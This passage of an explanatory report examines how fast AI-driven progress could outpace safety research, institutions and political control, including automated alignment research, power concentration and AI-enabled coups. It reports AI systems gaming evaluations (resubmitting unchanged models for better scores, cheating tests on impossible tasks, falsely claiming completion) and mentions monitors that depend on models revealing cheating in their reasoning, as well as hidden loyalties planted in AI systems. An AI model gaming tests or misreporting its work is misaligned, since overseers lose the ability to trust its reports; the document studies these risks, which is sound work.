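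This comparison may overstate Sonnet 5's success, because Chen and colleagues measured that success with the same kind of simulated conversation that the model was trying to improve. The two models are also close in ability, two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is an eighth of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. No one yet knows whether a system could align a far more capable successor.

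The study covers only faults that researchers already know how to measure, and new or very rare faults have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They caution that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some serious faults may appear only when a system has been working for days. If each experiment took three days, five automated researchers would need about three months to try 150 methods.

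Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. They reported no methods that came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such behaviour in its reasoning, but accepts that future models might not.

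### Research that looks right but is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, raise a more basic doubt in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, measure its performance and adjust the training. Alignment researchers can't measure alignment as directly, because they can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the powerful system. People are often bad at such judgments, so they can't reliably train AI to make them well.

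Training AI to satisfy human reviewers may make matters worse, because the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Current models already misrepresent their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as AI takes on work that is more difficult to check.

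They also worry that a large body of evidence may be much weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, they will all miss the fault half the time. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies faster than people can review them.

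In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. In alignment, people might not discover the mistake until they had released a dangerous system.

These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' results. AI may soon correct measurable faults very quickly while adding much less to people's understanding of those that can't be measured. Developers who see good scores on the measurable faults could then move faster than their understanding of the rest justifies. But Chan and colleagues note that AI may surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. Researchers would then have more time to respond, and perhaps useful help from these narrower systems.

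### Hardware that accumulates during a halt

Halting work on more capable AI would give safety research more time, but it could also make the next jump in capability larger if companies keep adding hardware in the meantime. In the models Ord discusses, the labour AI can supply equals its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A halt to research stops the software from improving, but computing power keeps growing as new data centres open.

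Suppose a company's computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario. Without a halt, it might train a model with four times today's computing power after one year, learn from it, and train another with sixteen times today's computing power after two. If it instead trains no new models for those two years, it can then go straight to sixteen times today's computing power without having learned from the model in between.

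It can also run sixteen times as many automated researchers on its existing software. Research then restarts at sixteen times its former pace if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, or at four times its former pace if they duplicate so much of one another's work that λ is only one half.

On this argument, it may be safer to let the acceleration begin while computing power is scarce, because it would then be slower and easier to control. This is a good reason not to halt research and then restart at full speed with all the accumulated hardware, but a weaker reason not to halt at all. A halt that also covered new data centres would leave no surplus computing power, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't train new models on them. After a halt, a company could also increase the computing power it uses in steps, though competition might make it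 unwilling to.

Safety researchers can use the extra hardware too. Growing computing power is partly why a halt lowers the risk so much in Gan's calculation. But he assumes the company develops its AI at the original speed after the halt. If it used the extra computing power to go faster, it could lose some or all of that benefit.

### How people could lose control slowly

People could also lose control gradually, without any machine trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and unintentionally because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.

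AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. Firms that leave decisions to AI may outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. As wages become a smaller share of income, people have less influence over what the economy produces. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from these changes can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes each further change harder to resist.

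Living standards might rise for a long time while this happened. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because competition would still push owners to replace people with AI.

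Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account, in which each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster, leaves out serious resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very powerful AI could provoke political movements and major conflicts, which might slow, divert or reverse the process.

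He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that people would lose the means to resist as they became less necessary. A strike, for example, works only while an employer needs the strikers. People would therefore have to resist early, and slow progress would give them more time to notice what was happening and organise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating decisions to AI becomes a permanent loss of control only when people no longer have a realistic way to take those decisions back.

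Even so, slower progress may not keep people in charge indefinitely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) considers a gradual transition more likely than a sudden one, but concludes that people would still eventually be unable to keep up with AI's thinking. They would then have to hand power to AI systems they trusted, or to digital copies of human minds that ran faster than biological ones. On that view, the main benefit of going slowly is more time to find out which systems deserve trust.

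### Safety progress compared with capability progress

Control depends most on how fast safety improves relative to capability. If both advanced ten times as fast as usual, people would reach each level of AI sooner, but with as much safety work done as before. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and stop it the "capability-control gap". There is no agreed way to measure either AI's capability or people's capacity to control it. They caution that a widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the existing safeguards have enough margin, and that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe.

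A simple calculation illustrates how speed could affect the balance. Suppose capability advances c times as fast as usual. Most safety work speeds up equally, but a share f keeps its ordinary pace because it involves long trials, human judgment or agreement between people. If the slow and fast parts have to follow one another, the safety work completed by the time AI reaches a given level, compared with the ordinary case, is

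1 / (1 + f(c − 1))

The table uses a tenfold acceleration for the decade case and a century of progress in one day for the hours case.

| Share of safety work that keeps its ordinary pace | Ordinary case | Decade case | Hours case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 92% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 100% | 18% | 0.005% |

In the scenario where progress takes hours, almost none of the safety work would be finished in time if even 1% of it was slow. Even if none of it was slow, people would have to trust machines to check other machines, and they would have no time to discover errors in the checks.

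In the decade case, safety research might or might not keep up with capability. If a tenth of the safety work is slow, safety progress falls to about half its usual rate relative to capability. Developers might make up the difference by running slow trials in parallel, starting them early and giving safety research a larger share of computing power. That would be much harder if half the work were slow. Bowkis and colleagues' argument suggests the slow share could be large, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest it is small for faults people can already measure.

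If progress continued at the ordinary pace, the balance between safety and capability would stay as it is, which may not be good enough. The Hugging Face incident suggests that current safeguards have little margin for error. People would have decades to improve those safeguards, but over the same decades they would also need to keep their influence over economies and governments that depended less and less on people.

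## Whether people and institutions could keep up

Even if people kept control of the machines, they would still have to decide what to do with what the machines made possible. Those decisions depend on human thought, elections, courts and negotiations, which don't speed up when research does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". If technology moves ten times as fast while everything else keeps its old pace, the effect is the same as if everything else had slowed down tenfold.

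They point out that if every process in history sped up equally, nothing would really change except that the same events would happen sooner. The trouble comes when some processes speed up more than others.

### A century of decisions in ten years

To show how large the difference could be, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In that scenario, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. If politics speeds up too, thirty former colonies become independent states with written constitutions within one year.

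If events had moved ten times faster in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a much riskier course.

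In the hours case, people would have no time to make decisions. If a century passed in ten hours, the missile crisis would last about 13 seconds. Nobody could read the ultimatum in that time, so the answer would have to come from a machine or from instructions people had written in advance.

Faster technological progress wouldn't necessarily shorten a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Ships took days to cross the Atlantic and governments took days to deliberate, and neither would have gone faster just because laboratories were discovering more. A crisis gets shorter only if the weapons or the decisions get faster. A tenfold acceleration would more likely make new weapons, and the disputes they cause, arrive ten times as often, leaving leaders less time between crises to learn from the last one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline about eight months after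 the missile crisis. At ten times the pace, nearly seven years' worth of new technology would have arrived in those eight months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment that avoids this problem. Suppose technology had developed when it did, but people had been awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They would have had a tenth as much time to understand each development and decide what to do about it. A century of change in a single day would be equivalent to being awake for less than two seconds a day.

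Many institutions also follow fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency was trying to hurry, but its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine still took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

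This table shows how much technological change, measured at the ordinary pace, would happen during some familiar processes in the decade case.

| Process | Usual length | Technological change in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an FDA advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Term of an American president | 4 years | 40 years |
| Approval of a new drug | 7 to 8 years | 70 to 80 years |
| Schooling from age six to eighteen | 12 years | 120 years |

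In the hours case, the whole century of change would be over before even the 15 days' notice had run out.

### Legislatures and regulators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI can go from an amusing toy to his "country of geniuses" in that time. He estimates that the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

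Amodei also thinks governments often have good reason to be slow, because they have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. Acting early is risky because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. It therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules, including ones that would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

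Amodei has an interest in these rules, since Anthropic would have to follow them and they might help or hurt it relative to its rivals. But if his account is right, only about two years passed between when nobody knew what to regulate and when regulation was already late, and Congress could easily take longer than that to pass a single law.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, MacAskill considered whether Congress could keep up by sitting day and night, with members taking turns. He doubted that this would be nearly enough, and agreed that lawmakers would probably be too slow even to adopt the idea. Sitting for all 168 hours of the week would give Congress only a little over three times as many hours as a fifty-hour working week. Members would still think at the same speed, and voters would need just as long to form an opinion.

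Slow institutions can also hold back the benefits of new technology. According to Amodei, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He expects AI to produce more promising drugs than this process can handle. He therefore wants agencies to decide now what evidence would justify replacing some animal tests or some trial patients with computer simulations. They could then switch as soon as the simulations proved reliable, but they might also relax their standards too early and let harmful drugs through.

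*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes no position on whether rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress, but MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects an intelligence explosion to be too fast and would like to slow it. He suggested that economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace, since China has already grown that fast. At 10% a year, an economy expands as much in 21 years as it would in a century at 2%. Fitting the same growth into ten years would require a rate of about 22% a year.

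So MacAskill's preferred speed is about five times the ordinary pace and half the speed of the decade case. China's experience is only limited evidence that institutions could cope with that speed, because China was largely adopting technologies that other countries had already invented and learned to regulate. A world at the frontier would face every problem for the first time.

### When attack outpaces defence

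Remedies often won't arrive as quickly as new dangers, Chan and colleagues argue, which would make it harder for people to keep up. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

Suppose AI could design a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it on the same day. If infections doubled every three days and nobody changed their behaviour, one case would become about a million after two months and a billion after three. If factories needed four months to produce enough doses, the vaccine would come too late despite being designed in a day. Lockdowns and masks would slow the spread, but people would need time to organise those too.

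The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that AI models that can help with biological weapons might appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that attackers might also get ahead with drones. They estimate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, and note that a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against.

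Cheaper technology doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. But reading a genome is very different from building a dangerous virus, and the cost fell over decades, so governments had time to watch for misuse.

Computer security is the most hopeful case, because attackers and defenders both work with software. Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace with each other. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, is less optimistic. AI has so far helped defenders monitor more systems and respond to attacks immediately, but the newest models may favour attackers, who need to succeed only once against defenders who have to protect everything.

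Whether attackers or defenders gain may depend on how much both invest. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models of invasions and of attacks on software. In these models, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first, then defenders once investment is high enough.

For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently and equally well. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and users haven't fixed. The last column assumes that users install only half of the fixes before an attack.

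| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if users install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 10 |
| 50% | 25 | about 38 |
| 90% | 9 | about 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Very capable AI nearly eliminates the danger if users install every fix, but if they install only half, better AI on both sides leaves attackers with more and more to exploit. Chan and colleagues say in a note that human organisations could slow defenders down even in computer security. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on life-support equipment, while an attacker has no reason to wait.

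People can prepare some defences without knowing exactly which attack will come. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, installing ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and setting up systems to detect new diseases. A government could do much of this within a few years, so it could still start during the decade case but not the hours case.

### Wages during industrialisation

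Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-studied example of workers waiting for the benefits of new technology. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Many people who started work in the 1780s died before these larger wage gains began.

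Allen attributes the delay to the demand for capital. New machines made investment more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners put much of their profit into more factories and machines. Once investment had caught up with the new technology, around the middle of the century, wages began to grow along with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using newer data, he estimates that output per worker grew by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. Wages grew by 18% over the same period if adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index, and by 35% and 46.5% according to two other recent studies. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%.

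Much of the disagreement about labour's share comes from the choice of prices. British factory goods became much cheaper, so wages rose faster relative to the price of what workers made than to the price of what they bought. Calculating labour's share requires the price of what workers made, but Allen had data only on the price of what they bought. Crafts is therefore more convincing on how national income was divided, though this doesn't change what workers could afford.

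On Crafts's figures, too, real earnings rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820. He attributes this mainly to slow growth in output per worker, which was less than 0.4% a year before 1830. The population was also growing so fast that, in earlier centuries, the growth would have cut wages by about a quarter. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor model for the current fear that AI will raise output quickly while workers' share of it collapses.

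It is a poor test of rapid change, because the change was so slow. But it does show that a gradual transition can bring several generations little benefit, so slow change doesn't guarantee that people will adapt comfortably.

If Allen is right that wages rise once investment catches up, a faster transition might shorten the wait for higher wages, because high profits from AI could pay for that investment sooner. But British owners needed people to run their new machines, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI and robots could eventually replace nearly all skilled human labour. In that case, more investment would produce more robots without raising wages, and most people would need another source of income.

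Amodei thinks rapid growth could pay for that income through taxes. In the meantime, he wants governments to slow job losses, for example by insuring workers against having to take a lower-paid job and by rewarding employers who keep their staff. He is willing to accept a less efficient economy in exchange for more time to adjust. If the transition took a decade, a government that took five years to agree on income support would leave people without it for half of that time.

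### Electricity and the spread of AI

All of this assumes that new technology reaches people almost as soon as someone invents it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that it will take longer. Inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, they say, and each takes time. In work where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do.

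The central analogy in *AI as Normal Technology* is electrification. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920. Older factories used one large steam engine to drive all their machines through shafts and belts. Replacing only the engine with an electric motor brought little benefit. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

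Towards the end of 2025 it looked as if AI might be spreading slowly too. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from a Census Bureau survey that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. Other surveys found more use but little growth. In one, the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day rose from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year.

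Later figures differ partly because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until late 2025 it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, so the new results aren't directly comparable with the old ones. On the new question, use has clearly grown. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of American businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026. Use is more common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

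If businesses kept adopting AI at this rate, half of them would be using it in about three years, much sooner than factories switched to electric motors. But the survey counts a business as using AI if it did so at all in the previous two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Many firms now seem to be like factories that had bought an electric motor but hadn't yet rearranged the building.

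The executives in this survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Neither result would transform the economy. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Census Bureau study, reports that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI and that two thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to help people with their existing tasks.

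These averages could hide harm to young people trying to start their careers. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but hires fewer beginners lays nobody off, and its total employment may barely change for a year or two. To measure this harm, economists have to follow employment by age within each occupation, which a survey of whole firms can't do.

### Slow adoption as protection

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, people might have decades to adapt even if AI improved very quickly. A hospital that introduced AI one department at a time could correct its mistakes before they spread. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan says the effects of AI will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience and promote adoption.

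This is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a year or two, but it offers less protection against attacks. One group could release an engineered virus while nearly every hospital was still deciding whether to buy AI software, and slow adoption would weaken the hospitals' defences. Slow adoption also does little to restrain AI companies, which were using AI to write most of their code by 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the blog oliviahelens, accepts that adoption in such fields is slow but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how much AI will change.

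Products can also reach the public before firms or governments reorganise. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later defence of the essay, says that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the harm that some flattering chatbots did to their users' mental health. Election manipulation, which many people had thought imminent, has not materialised.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such surprises that people shouldn't try to prevent the worst harms of future AI too early. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they expect safety laws passed now to aim at the wrong targets. They compare such early efforts to preparing for an industrial world at the start of the first Industrial Revolution. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that much would be impossible to foresee, just as someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict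 the next century's problems would have missed many of them.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty. People can wait for problems to appear before dealing with them if change is slow, but waiting would leave too little time to respond if a century of change takes ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare emergency plans and put them into effect as evidence emerges. Little would be lost by making such plans if rapid change never came. They address part of the objection about wrong targets, although a plan can still fail if its writers misjudge the emergency.

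More generally, it is reassuring that people have adapted to enormous changes before. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the twentieth century, despite its wars and famines, left the world richer, freer and better informed. But people usually learned by trial and error over whole lifetimes. They also had some luck, since a different decision by Arkhipov or Kennedy could have led to nuclear war. The record is encouraging about change at the ordinary pace, but it is much weaker evidence about change ten times faster.

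### AI advisers

The machines that speed up technology could also help people deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to check facts, forecast the effects of policies and find agreements that human negotiators would miss. For example, two rival governments could give their secrets to AI negotiators that reported only the final deal and then deleted everything else. There is some early evidence that AI can improve people's judgment. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

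How much AI would help institutions keep up depends on which parts of a decision it can take over. Suppose a government needs 100 days to make a decision, 80 for gathering and analysing information and 20 for officials to discuss it and consult the public. If AI did the first part instantly, the decision would still take 20 days, which is only five times as fast. If progress sped up tenfold, people would have to finish their part in ten days to keep pace. If a century of progress happened in a single day, a decision that normally takes a year would have to take about 14 minutes, including all human discussion.

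Governments may also be slow to use the advice. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to hand over decisions to AI much sooner than governments, which have to worry about data privacy, purchasing rules and whether the public would accept it. In 2025, he and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. A government could fix that problem fairly quickly by changing its rules and training its staff.

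Politicians' willingness to listen is harder to change. They already choose many of their advisers for loyalty and shared beliefs instead of expertise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that they will also prefer AI systems that agree with them. People who know how persuasive AI can be might also distrust it too much and ignore good advice. A leader who couldn't tell which of two conflicting AI advisers was right would have to trust one or spend time finding out.

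Machine advisers could therefore help a great deal in the decade case, when leaders would still have days or weeks to make important decisions and could learn from experience which systems to trust. In the hours case, the machines would have to make almost every decision themselves instead of advising people.

### What can be left to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if superintelligence will solve problems far better than people can, it makes sense to focus on aligning it and leave some problems for it to solve. For example, they see little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do the same work much faster. The extra spending would help only patients who needed treatment before then.

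They argue that other problems can't wait, because some will arise before a superintelligence exists to help, and others will arise later, when the best chance to deal with them has already passed. The table applies their reasoning to several examples.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Largely | AI will soon far outdo any extra human effort |
| Rules for building materials atom by atom | Mostly | The technology will probably come late, though a few experts should start now |
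| Defence against engineered diseases | No | The danger may come first, and stockpiles take time to build |
| An attempt to seize power with AI | No | Weaker AI might be enough, and the winners would then control the superintelligence |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting the first rules now, and these may last |
| Rules for settling other stars | Yes, if nobody starts yet | Countries could agree to delay settlement until they have better advice |

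Early rules can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not be able to hurry the governments involved. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so voters and shareholders who wanted more responsible leaders in charge when superintelligence arrived would have to choose them beforehand.

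Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each had some chance of building superintelligence first. They might agree now to respect each other's independence and share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20% of an enormously richer world is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to sign. The agreement would also need a way to hold the winner to its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit would be very difficult to arrange.

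A faster transition shortens the dangerous period in which AI is strong enough to cause great harm but not yet able to prevent it. This is an advantage if the superintelligence is aligned and its remedies need little physical work. But a faster transition also leaves less time for everything people have to settle themselves. If the transition took a decade, a government could still negotiate a treaty or build a vaccine factory after it saw the first signs of acceleration. If it took hours, the government would need to have finished both before the transition began, when many people would still doubt that one was coming.

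## Who would hold power and whose values would last

Even if alignment succeeds and AI systems reliably do what they are told, people would have to worry about who gives the orders. A fast transition could turn a small advantage into a very large one, and whoever gained it might be able to keep it for good.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose one country's technology is six months ahead of another's at today's pace of progress. The leader then automates its research and advances ten times as fast, and the rival does the same six months later. In those six months the leader makes five years' worth of progress at today's pace and the rival makes half a year's worth, so the gap grows from half a year of progress to five years. It stays at five years while both advance at the new speed, although the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. In the model used by Chan and colleagues,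 AI research could reach this tenfold speed within about a year and a half of full automation.

This table shows the largest gap that opens between them, measured in progress at the ordinary pace.

| Lead on the calendar | Ordinary case | Ten times as fast | A century in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | about 4 years |
| One day | 1 day | 10 days | 100 years |
| Six months | 6 months | 5 years | 100 years |

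If progress eventually leveled off near the limits of what technology allows, the rival would reach that point six months after the leader, and the gap would close again. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival can't later undo.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies on the same growth path, one with a head start of c. At time t, the follower's size is e^(t^n) and the leader's is e^((t + c)^n). Suppose the head start is 1. If n is 1, growth is steady and the leader stays 2.7 times as large as the follower. If n is 2, growth keeps accelerating, and the leader is 2.7 times as large at time 0, about 20 times at time 1 and about 150 times at time 2.

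Real countries also grow at different rates. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%, the faster one takes 71 years to become twice as large as the other. If both rates were ten times higher, it would take less than nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries might pull ahead, because they can save and reinvest more of their output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Countries that took the fewest safety precautions might also gain, and more careful countries might then lower their standards to keep up.

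### When a lead becomes decisive

A technological lead doesn't automatically let a country dominate its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was very large, and few Americans wanted another war. If technology advanced ten times faster, a lead of less than five months would be equivalent to that four-year lead, but the leading country might be just as unable or unwilling to use it.

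Chan and colleagues give the example of cyberspace, where a modest military lead might become decisive. An attacker who broke into an automated army's computers might be able to disable the army or take command of it. But a rival with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines could still threaten to retaliate, so the leader would also have to find the submarines or shoot down the missiles.

A leader might also dominate without fighting anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russia, partly because of better weapons, expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that modern Russia is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited. A country or company with a temporary lead in robotics could expand in a similar way in space. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first built an industry off the planet could eventually far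 outgrow everyone else. Other star systems might be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to settle them could keep them indefinitely.

These land grabs depend on heavy industry, which could not expand very far in a transition lasting only hours. If the transition took a decade, a leader would have more time to build, but its rivals would also have more time to object or follow. Rivals would be more likely to intervene if international law already banned such seizures.

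### Why rivals might strike first

A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of missile defence. A nuclear power with an effective shield could attack without fear of retaliation. If the leading power expected others to build such shields, it might feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage. A weaker country could also attack out of fear that a stronger one will soon be too far ahead to challenge.

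Suppose a government would lose 100 units of whatever it values if another country came to dominate it. It believes that bombing or sabotaging that country's data centres would prevent this, but that it would lose 20 units on average by doing so, including losses from retaliation. Striking then has the lower expected loss if the chance of domination is above 20%. A five-year gap in technology could raise the chance above 20% when a six-month gap would not, even if neither government had become more hostile.

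Speed also gives an uncertain government more reason to act on suspicion, because waiting even a month for more information might mean acting too late, whereas in a slower race it could wait a year. If the transition took only hours, a rival would have no time to attack once it had begun. The rival would have to attack beforehand, based on rumours, or rely on machines programmed to retaliate. Advanced AI might make threats of retaliation impossible to withdraw, which would strengthen deterrence but could make a false alarm catastrophic.

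Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents, agree to report early signs of an acceleration, and make clear in advance how they would try to deter one another from scaling up automated research. These measures would make surprise and misunderstanding less likely, but they would do less for a government that correctly believed it was about to be dominated. That government would need some assurance about how the winner would behave.

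### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A small group could also use AI against its own country. Even dictators need people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can refuse orders that an automated army perfectly aligned with its commander would carry out. For example, the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

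*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this danger could arise. A leader might require the government's AI systems to obey one person instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a hidden loyalty that nobody notices until it is too late. Or a few people might have access to much more capable AI than everyone else and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

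A fast transition makes the third route much easier. Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. If a company kept its systems to itself for six months while technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, its leaders would have tools five years ahead of those available to courts, journalists and legislators. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with such access might use AI to persuade important decision-makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the frontier might build its own automated force from scratch.

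The other two routes depend less on speed. Armies and civil services might replace most of their staff with machines even if progress continued at its ordinary pace, and a coup would then need just as few accomplices. Slower change would give legislatures time to decide, before each step, whose orders the machines must refuse. They could require government AI to follow the law, require its instructions to be published, and give each branch of government its own systems. Such safeguards can take years to establish. Politicians might not use the time well, especially if they feared that another country was automating its army faster.

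Some of the harm would depend on what the winners did. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, so it would take about 210 years at that pace and 21 years at ten times the pace. An enormously rich ruler who cared even slightly about other people could therefore make them all comfortable, but those people would have no way to make the ruler do it.

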